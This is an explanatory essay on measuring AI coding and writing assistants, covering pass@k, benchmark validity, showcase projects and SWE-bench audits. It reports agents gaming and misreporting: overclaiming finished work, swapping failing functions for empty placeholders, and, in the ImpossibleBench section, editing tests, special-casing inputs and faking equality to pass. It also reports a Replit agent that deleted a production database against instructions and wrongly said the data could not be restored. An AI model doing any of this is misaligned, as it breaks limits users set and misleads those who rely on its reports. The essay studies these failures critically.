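# Evaluating AI Coding and Writing Assistants: Demonstrations and Everyday Reliability

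## What it means for an assistant to be reliable

An AI coding or writing assistant is a product that uses a language model to help a person write software or prose. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. People judge these assistants by watching demonstrations, running automated tests, asking experts and users for ratings, and measuring how people's work changes when they have one. These methods often give conflicting results. The same assistant may write a playable game from a one-sentence request and then fail to rename a variable consistently across three files. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the word "reliable" while judging different forms of assistance or asking different questions about them.

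### Completion, chat and agents

A completion assistant suggests the next text at the cursor. When a programmer types the name of a function that should count the days between two dates, the editor suggests its body. When someone writing an email types "Thank you for", the mail program suggests the rest of the sentence. A chat assistant replies to a request, and the user can copy, edit or ignore the reply. A programmer might paste in an error message and ask what caused it, and a job applicant might paste in a cover letter and ask for a version half as long.

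A coding agent works over many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands without a person approving each one. Its user may give it a bug report and get back a pull request, a proposed code change that someone then reviews. Agents also write prose. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents a software team's backlog of outstanding work and asked for a planning brief. People have usually read a one-line completion when they accept it, but an agent's user may see only a closing message and a change hundreds of lines long.

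Each of these products combines a model with a harness, which consists of the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, and the rules for trimming the conversation when it grows too long. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule). The model scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. Costs can differ more than scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the same model scored 52.1% on a set of terminal tasks in one harness and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens, the word fragments that providers bill for.

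Most comparisons of harnesses use only one run per harness, which is a weakness because scores also vary when the same setup is rerun. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models through three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from public Python projects, and compared the differences between harnesses with those between plain reruns. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness led across all the models, but some pairings showed larger differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger set of easier tasks, a deficit associated with replies being cut off at the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses on the hard tasks. The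 choice of harness often matters little but occasionally matters a lot, and readers can't tell which from the model's name, which is a reason to evaluate the model and harness together.

### Four questions

Someone who calls an assistant reliable may have any of four questions in mind: whether it can ever do the task, how often it succeeds, whether the user notices when it fails, and whether the user is better off with it.

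A demonstration shows a selected success without the full record of attempts, so a viewer can learn only that the assistant is able to do the task, not how often it succeeds. The success shown may have come on the first attempt or the fortieth. Agent developers make the same distinction in their own testing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks that at first measure "Can we do this at all?" and, once an agent passes them regularly, are kept to measure "Can we still do this reliably?"

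How often an assistant fails is a separate matter from whether anyone notices. When a program crashes on opening, the user notices immediately and loses about a minute. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a failure in which every visible sign pointed to success. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to the main repository and reported "Done." But the pull request it was meant to update drew on a different branch, in a contributor's own copy of the project, so the work never reached it.

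Whether an assistant leaves the user better off depends on how often it fails, how often the user notices, and how much time each failure wastes. Suppose a correct draft saves ten minutes, a failure that the user spots at once wastes five, and a failure that the user misses wastes an hour. If the assistant succeeds 80% of the time, a user who catches every failure gains seven minutes per task on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5), while a user of the same assistant who catches none loses four (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60).

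### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures separate "can it ever" from "how often". The probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds is pass@k, which became a standard measure for code with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The probability that all k attempts succeed is pass^k, read "pass hat k". Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly for every customer who makes it. Evaluators average both measures over the tasks in a set. If an assistant succeeds on a task with probability p, and attempts are independent, then for that task

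pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With k = 1 the two are equal. As k grows, pass@k climbs and pass^k falls, unless p is exactly 0 or 1.

That exception matters more than it looks. Take ten tasks and two assistants. Assistant A always succeeds on eight of the tasks and never on the other two. Assistant B succeeds 80% of the time on every one of them. Their average success is identical, and over five attempts per task they look like this:

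| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Assistant B | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |

When each task is attempted five times, A succeeds every time on eight tasks and fails every time on the other two. B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, so it almost always completes a given task at least once. Its chance of failing all five times is 0.2^5, or 0.03%, while its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.8^5, or just under a third.

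*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The paper measures four dimensions of reliability, including repeatability, and borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering the principle that failing in expected ways is preferable to failing rarely but unpredictably. In daily work, this principle favours the predictable agent. After a few weeks, its user knows that it cannot, for example, handle time zones or write a convincing opening paragraph, does those things by hand, and can trust the rest. Someone using the agent that fails at random has to keep checking every output, because any of them might be wrong.

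A has an advantage only once its user has learned which tasks not to give it. If either assistant gets five different tasks, drawn at random from a large pool with the same mix, the chance that all five succeed is again about a third. The user can learn which tasks to withhold only if the failures are visible, and they may not be. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 agent runs on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted an answer every time and solved 44% of the tasks. Its failures were often silent, confident and the same from run to run. The analysis covers only four models and does not give a general failure rate, but it shows that an assistant can be consistently wrong without its user learning from the failures.

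B is the better tool when its user has a quick, trustworthy way to check the results. The user can rerun B until an attempt passes, which takes 1.25 attempts on average, and get nearly everything done, including the two tasks that A can never do. Jarmak therefore ties the choice of measure to how people work, with pass@k for supervised workflows in which someone picks among alternatives and pass^k for work that must finish correctly with nobody watching.

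Real assistants fall between A and B. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on simulated retail customer service. It succeeded on about 61% of tasks in a single attempt, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on about 25% of tasks. An assistant like B with a 61% success rate would have succeeded all eight times on 2% of tasks, and one like A would have done so on 61%.

In practice, p is unknown, so evaluators estimate it from a limited number of runs. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes by dividing the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power, which gives 33% here, overestimates pass^5 on average because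 a lucky sample raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

### Validity and ground truth

These calculations assume that someone can tell a success from a failure. Ground truth is what evaluators check the output against, such as a known answer, a set of tests, or an airline's database that shows whether a reservation exists. Validity is the degree to which the score measures what the user cares about. A measurement can have one without the other. For example, a dictionary is excellent ground truth for spelling, but a count of spelling mistakes is almost no help in judging whether an essay is worth reading.

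Code has an unusual advantage in evaluation because a computer can run it. Before 2021, most evaluators compared the text of a model's program with that of a reference solution. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* rejected that method because many different programs can do the same job. It instead counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, small checks that give the program an input and compare its output with the correct one.

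Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many test cases to the HumanEval benchmark and found that almost every score fell, by up to 19.3% at pass@1. Some of the benchmark's own reference solutions were also wrong and needed repair. The models are old now, but this limitation of tests doesn't depend on which models are used. A test program may also report success after finding no tests to run, as Jarmak notes.

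Prose seldom has even a partial check of this kind. An evaluator can look up whether a cited article exists, whether a figure matches its source, or whether a summary includes the required facts. But most of what readers want from writing can't be looked up, and it depends on the purpose. Anthropic notes that, among research reports, a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards, and that experts may disagree about whether either one is comprehensive.

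Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that AI evaluations generally have weak validity. They collect 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which they see a gap between good scores and practical usefulness. For coding, they mainly blame what they call proxy displacement, in which a convenient measure replaces what it was supposed to indicate. About 40% of the completions that Pearce and colleagues examined from GitHub Copilot, an early completion assistant, contained a recognised type of security weakness, which unit-test pass rates did not reveal. For prose, their example is E-rater, the essay-scoring program of the testing company ETS. It relied on features such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and length, and it consistently awarded scores to nonsensical essays generated by another program, BABEL.

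Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that evaluators should instead measure utility, the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the system. This change can be measured against two baselines. Comparing people who have the assistant with people who don't, at the same point in time, measures the value of the help. Comparing what people can do unaided after months of use with what they could do unaided at the start measures the assistant's effect on their skill. One result can be positive while the other is negative. Results can also differ between people. In Mondal and Bhardwaj's invented example of a company buying a coding assistant, senior engineers gain while juniors lose.

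Mondal and Bhardwaj consider the objection that all this shows only that some benchmarks are bad, and that better ones would close the gap between scores and usefulness. They grant that harder tests and fresher tasks help, but reply that making a test harder does not make fluent output correct, and that a test taken on one day cannot record what happens to a user over a year. That reply seems right. The evidence for their wider claim is weaker. They selected cases that display the gap, which leaves open how common it is. Some entries are inferences from older research, such as the suggestion that AI summaries "plausibly" weaken memory by sparing students the effort of recall. Their collection still supports the modest conclusion that matters here, that a good benchmark score is not sufficient evidence of usefulness.

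### Sycophancy, overconfidence and overclaiming

Three patterns in what assistants write make their failures harder to notice, and people often run them together.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user where accuracy calls for disagreement or criticism. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives a minimal example in which the user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the assistant confirms it. Agreeing would have been correct if the user had written 6, so agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy. The same paper treats exaggerated praise of the user as a separate behaviour, which can accompany a right or wrong answer. In writing, sycophancy often appears as kinder feedback once the user claims to have written the text, a finding that *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports from earlier research. Definitions still vary, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that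 the ways studies measure sycophancy make their results hard to compare.

An assistant is overconfident when it states more certainty than its success rate justifies. Suppose it says it is 95% sure of each of a hundred bug fixes, and seventy of them work. It is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match its success rate, and a user who relies on the 95% figure will check too little. A single confident mistake would not show this, because even a perfectly calibrated assistant is wrong about five times in a hundred when it is 95% sure.

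Overclaiming is reporting work or results that the assistant's own record contradicts. For example, an agent overclaims if it writes that it has reviewed every file in a folder when its action log shows that it opened only half of them. Smyth and colleagues, who built a test for this behaviour, stress that the definition requires no guess about intent and does not depend on the quality of the work. The agent's report would be false even if the unopened files were harmless and the review's conclusions were correct.

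A single closing message can contain sycophancy, overconfidence and an overclaim: "Your plan was right, this will certainly work, and all the tests pass." If the log shows no test run, an evaluator can establish the overclaim from that one session. The evaluator needs a long series of such assurances and their outcomes to establish overconfidence, and an independent judgement of the plan's quality to establish sycophancy.

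## Demonstrations and showcase projects

A demonstration proves that a result is possible under the conditions in which someone produced it. That can be useful to know, especially when most people thought the result was not yet possible. But viewers seldom see the failed attempts or learn who chose the task, how much people helped, what the result cost, or whether anyone was still using it a month later.

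### Selection among attempts

Suppose an assistant succeeds at a task 20% of the time, and its makers film ten attempts. Their chance of getting at least one success is pass@10, which is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. With enough attempts, even a much worse assistant will usually produce a success they can publish.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success to show, 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
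|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a viewer initially thinks an assistant is equally likely to have a success rate of 20% or 80%. If she watches one unselected attempt and it succeeds, she should become 80% confident that its success rate is 80% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2)). If the makers made ten attempts and chose a success to show her, she should be only 53% confident (1 ÷ (1 + 0.89)), because an assistant with a 20% success rate has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The two films could be identical, so she needs to know about the attempts she didn't see.

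Demonstrations can mislead without anyone being dishonest. If a thousand people give an agent a weekend project and only the fifty with remarkable results post them, readers see fifty truthful accounts of success and none of the other 950 results. Choosing the tasks has a similar effect. If an assistant always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, its makers can demonstrate it live, with no retakes, on the tasks it can do, and the audience will not see its weaknesses.

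### Devin

Cognition, an AI start-up, launched the coding agent Devin in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer. In one launch video, Devin appeared to complete a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, by installing and running a machine-learning project without help. In a rebuttal on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs, the programmer Carl Brown found that the customer had asked for instructions for running the software on a cloud server, which Devin did not deliver. Some of the errors that Devin fixed on screen were in code that Devin itself had written.

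Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, consider that rebuttal decisive. It disproved the claim that Devin had done the customer's job, but the video still showed an agent installing software, reading error messages and trying again over many steps, which few products could do at the time. Alongside the video, Cognition reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a benchmark of real bug reports. This was about three times the previous best, but Devin still failed on roughly six issues out of seven.

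Husain and his co-authors at the AI company Answer.AI spent a month giving Devin tasks of their own. The first was to copy data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, which Devin did in about an hour with only a few minutes of human attention. Whitaker then had Devin build a tracker for the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn, giving all his instructions from his phone. Both tasks succeeded, so a post written at that point would have reported no failures.

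The team extended the test to twenty tasks and counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service did not support. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, gave up, and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. The team was bothered more by being unable to predict the failures than by their number, since tasks resembling the early successes also failed.

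With only 20 tasks, 3 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, even if the tasks were random draws from the team's work. The count also depends on judgement. One of the successes was a set of research notes whose code did not entirely work but gave the user the general idea he wanted. Three of the failures involved nbdev, a tool for developing software in notebooks that Answer.AI relies on and many other companies do not use. A team with more conventional code might have had better results. Still, the trial includes a list of every task and its outcome, which the launch video lacked.

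Some users found Devin more useful once they demanded less of it. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), a user at the company Liquid AI explains why the company kept its subscription. Devin had disappointed him at first, but he learned to expect it to complete 30–50% of the work, and to split large functions into smaller ones that were easier to test.

Answer.AI's result is now out of date. Eighteen months after Devin's launch, Cognition (2025) said Devin had moved from small projects to work inside engineering teams at thousands of companies. This is a vendor's claim about adoption and doesn't show how often Devin succeeds. The size of the projects that agents have since completed is better evidence of the change, since the version of Devin that Answer.AI tried got stuck collecting 25 papers from Google Scholar.

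### A C compiler from sixteen agents

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C in early 2026. The agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. The agents had no internet access, and nobody approved their steps.

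Carlini still did a good deal of work, mostly on the tests and feedback the agents used to judge their progress. He found high-quality compiler test suites, wrote scripts that checked the compiler on open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, the agents began breaking old features whenever they added new ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on every change.

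The test suites also let 16 agents work at once, because each could take a different failing test. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved the problem with a new harness that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files.

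The agents had a correct compiler to check their own against. A team asking agents to build something with no existing equivalent would need another way to locate the errors.

Carlini is unusually open about the result's limits. The compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its output for that stage exceeds 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The demonstration video used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Even with all optimisations on, the compiler generates less efficient code than GCC does with them all off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but did not fully succeed, and fixes often broke something that had worked.

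Anthropic published the compiler's source code so outsiders could judge it. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed it, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes his description of it as a "competent textbook implementation". This fits Carlini's own view that the code is reasonable but well below what an expert would write. Carlini built the compiler to find out what models could just barely do, and does not offer it as a replacement for a real one. A lecture on parallel agents at UT Austin likewise presents it as proof of capability, not as a way teams should normally work.

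### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is software for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. If they forget, the program slowly fills the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 agents at a time. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner, now an Anthropic employee, was using one of the company's unreleased models.

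Bun already had a test suite written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite makes about 1.39 million checks. The agents used the failures as a work queue. In the first full automated run, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. Before merging the new code, Sumner made sure that the tests were really running and that none had been skipped or deleted.

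Sumner began by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. This discussion became a written guide for the agents. He tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others, which did not share its context, looked for reasons it was wrong.

For most of the 11 days, he read the outputs and changed the instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a workspace issued commands that disrupted one another's unfinished work, and he had to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. A single request left unattended for 11 days would not have produced this result.

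Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to the reliance on tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that failed to catch the old version's many bugs should be good enough to catch those in a million lines of unreviewed code. "Unreviewed" is too strong, since agents reviewed every line and Sumner read much of the code himself. But Kelley is right about the tests, as Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all of which the team has since fixed.

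One of them came from an expression that looked almost identical in both languages. In Zig, code inside an "assert" check runs in every build, but the Rust check that the agents used is removed from release builds, along with any code inside it. One such check also registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked in the developers' debug builds but sometimes broke in the release builds that users ran.

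The Rust compiler provided a second check, and it catches the kind of memory mistake that the old tests had missed. But it can't guarantee the safety of code inside blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for it. A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such blocks and flagged some functions that the code wrongly presented as safe. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a public bug report about one function that could return references to memory that was no longer valid, even though the code had passed the tests.

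Prisma (2026), which hosts applications on Bun in production, had run into a memory leak and a pool of database connections that froze after a paused server resumed. A script that repeatedly read the same file passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 repetitions on the old version, but peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 repetitions on the Rust version. The connection pool also recovered on the Rust version. Prisma concludes only that the Rust version behaved better under Prisma's own conditions.

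Sumner also writes that Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. In August, Bun (2026) released the first stable version in Rust. Months of use are much stronger evidence than a video of the tests passing, though they cannot rule out hidden faults.

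It is less clear how far other teams can repeat this. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks that similar migrations will probably succeed given a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on the model. Willison quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who thinks people undersell the port when they point out that the agents had an old version to compare against. Dix argues that agents can produce highly complex software if someone builds a way to verify it and gives proper direction. That seems right, but his condition excludes much daily work, since few requests come with a million checks and a finished program that already behaves correctly in most respects.

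Sumner needed only one successful port, so the success rate hardly mattered to him once people could use his version. A company considering its own port would care how often ports succeed, but his one success can't show that. His estimate that three engineers would have needed a year can't show it either. That estimate is a guess about work nobody did, whereas randomised trials measure time savings.

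### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his production database although he had told it to make no changes. The database held live records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent wrote that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from production databases.

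The story spread widely as evidence that coding agents are unreliable. It proves that this agent, with the access it had, could delete a live database against instructions. But it is no better evidence of how often that happens than a launch video is of how often an agent succeeds. If agents deleted a database once in every 100,000 sessions, the chance of at least one deletion in a million sessions would be over 99.99%. The same would be true if they did it once in every hundred sessions. Readers would see a very similar post in either case, because people don't write about sessions in which nothing was deleted.

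A single failure can still justify action when the harm is large and the precaution is easy to take, so Replit had reason to keep its agent away from live data without knowing how often such failures happen. A company deciding whether to let agents write its software needs to know how often they fail, how much harm the failures do, and how valuable the successes are, which Lemkin's experience can't show.

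### The case for demonstrations

Demonstrations often reveal new abilities before anyone has built a test for them. A benchmark made of small bug reports could not have shown that agents can translate half a million lines of working software. Even Kelley, who is mostly critical of Bun's engineering, admits that he had not thought the technology was ready. One genuine success refutes the belief that a task is impossible, however many failures came before it.

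Demonstrations also produce something others can examine. Brown could compare the Devin video with the original job posting, and Lattner could read the compiler's code, which let them learn more than they could have from a percentage score. Inspection works best when the makers publish the product along with the instructions, the tests and an account of what went wrong, as Carlini and Sumner largely did.

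Carlini's project also allows a comparison between models, because he gave successive models the same task. Earlier models in the Opus 4 series could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. The results show that models were improving quickly at this task, but not how often Opus 4.6 would succeed again if Carlini started over from scratch.

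## Automated tests, and whether maintainers accept the code that passes

Evaluators who use a benchmark, unlike the makers of a demonstration, choose the tasks before they see any results and count every failure, so they can estimate how often an assistant succeeds. The best-known benchmark for coding agents has been SWE-bench Verified. Its score is the share of tasks on which an agent's code passes a set of tests. Those tests sometimes fail good code or pass bad code. The software's maintainers turned down much of the passing code that researchers showed them.

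### From a bug fix to a scored task

Every task in SWE-bench Verified began as an ordinary repair to a public Python project. Someone reported a problem on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and someone else wrote a pull request that fixed it. As Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), the benchmark's creators collected pull requests that maintainers had merged and that added or changed tests. For each one, they restored the project to its state just before the merge.

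The agent gets this older copy of the project and the text of the problem report. In one task, a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reports that a function for solving xⁿ = a (mod p) leaves out the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The agent has to find the function in SymPy's files, work out the missing case and return a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. It never sees the human-written fix, called the gold patch, or the tests that came with it.

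Evaluators then apply the agent's patch and run two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the code handles the reported case. The "pass-to-pass" tests already pass on the old code and should still pass, so they catch patches that break something else. Nobody reads the code, and the agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

Reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the project could finish about 90% of the 500 tasks within an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. Nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that an agent can fix small, clearly described bugs in famous Python projects. Many programmers mostly work on private code that no model was trained on, and the requests they get are much vaguer.

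### Tests that reject correct code

"Verified" refers to a clean-up by OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench checked by three engineers for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and kept 500. By early 2026 the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

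OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires a specific detail of the human solution. For example, one task is to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function any other name fails before the tests check what the code does.

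In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests check behaviour that the task description doesn't ask for. In the SymPy task, for example, the gold patch fixed three reported bugs and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives only one of the reports. Models often fix that bug and fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% refers to the 138 tasks OpenAI picked, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI picked those 138 because a strong model struggled with them. Unfair tests are one cause of such struggles, so the other 362 tasks probably have fewer flaws of this kind. Still, 16% is well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated after inspecting 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve. If no agent could legitimately pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. With the best models already at 81%, a gap of a point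 or two between them would mean very little.

### Solutions seen in training

Some models were passing tasks that they should have failed. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It had evidently learned this from Django's public release notes.

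To find out how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, changing its approach over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix, or the exact wording of the description, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the fix and the description when given only a task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

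These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. Even if every test were perfect, a ranking of models could be wrong because one company's training data may include more of the solutions than another's. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks.

The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too. It published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers supervising AI agents, which could run the tests and examine failed attempts, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed every suspicious task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).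 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark about five months after making it.

The flaws can lower or raise scores. Some tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions, which can make a capable agent fail. Others had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Thin tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

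By the AI-assisted count, about 23% of tasks were unfair to the agent. An agent that failed all of those and passed everything else would score about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks the auditors considered unfair. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or memorized the real change. OpenAI had earlier found some leaked solutions in SWE-bench Pro, though they were fewer and less complete than those in Verified.

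### Tests that accept wrong code

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for unfair failures and covered only tasks that a model tended to fail, so the audit could not show how many successes were undeserved. Brand and Denain note that undeserved successes can arise because evaluators run only the test files that changed along with the human fix. When Wang and colleagues ran projects' complete test suites, they found that some patches that had counted as successes broke other features.

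A patch may also contain changes unrelated to the problem. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,724 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified and counted 2,717 separate edits that were unnecessary for the fix. The tests still pass, but a maintainer has to read the extra code and keep it working.

In daily work, coding agents often write the tests as well as the code. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, sorted 86,156 test-file changes from five coding agents' pull requests according to how firmly each one checks a result. In 80.2% of them, the check was weak or there was no explicit check. A test without a check can still catch a crash, but it will not fail if the program returns the wrong number. Banik classified the files by their syntax and read only 384 of them closely, so the figure may include some tests whose checks are in another file.

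A simple way to check a test is to run it on the code from before the fix. If it passes there too, it can't show that the fix achieved anything. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software run faster, ran this check on 28 fixes that maintainers had merged. For 17 of them, the new tests passed on the old, slow code.

### Agents that exploit the tests

An agent can also pass by gaming the tests instead of solving the problem, for example by deleting the ones that fail. The score doesn't reveal this, because it counts such a patch as a success, just like one that fixes the bug. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this behavior by giving agents tasks whose tests no legitimate solution can pass.

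Researchers took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions imply that a function should return 4 for a certain input, the "one-off" version of the task has a test that requires 5. The "conflicting" version has one test that requires 4 and another that requires 5. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers threw out any altered version that the human fix or an empty patch could still pass. They told the agents to follow the instructions over the tests, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent can pass only by disobeying, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats, and the ideal score is zero.

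GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks built from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles from LiveCodeBench. Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. These included writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the output needed to pass, counting calls to a function so that it gives a different answer the second time, and returning an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with.

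Small changes in the set-up had large effects on how often agents cheated. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest one. Wording mattered less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised the rate from 54% to 66%. Letting GPT-5 end a task by flagging it for a human worked better on these tasks, reducing its cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 54% to 9%, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also lowered the agents' scores on ordinary tasks.

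Evaluators hide the tests in SWE-bench Verified, so its scores probably include little cheating of this kind. A developer at work usually leaves the tests in the same folder as the code, where the agent can read and change them, so ImpossibleBench is more relevant to daily use than to the leaderboard. However, its rates don't measure how often agents fake everyday work, because every task in it is impossible, whereas on most ordinary tasks an agent can pass by solving the problem. The models also date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for later ones, but the method still applies, as does the practical advice to make tests read-only and give the agent permission to stop.

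### Questions about code

Programmers also ask assistants to explain code, and evaluators can't score an explanation by running it. Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026), in *RubberDuckBench*, collected 15 such questions from comments that reviewers had left on real pull requests in Java, Python and C++. In one case, a programmer had changed how a line of C++ looks up a value in a table, and the reviewer wanted to know what difference the change made.

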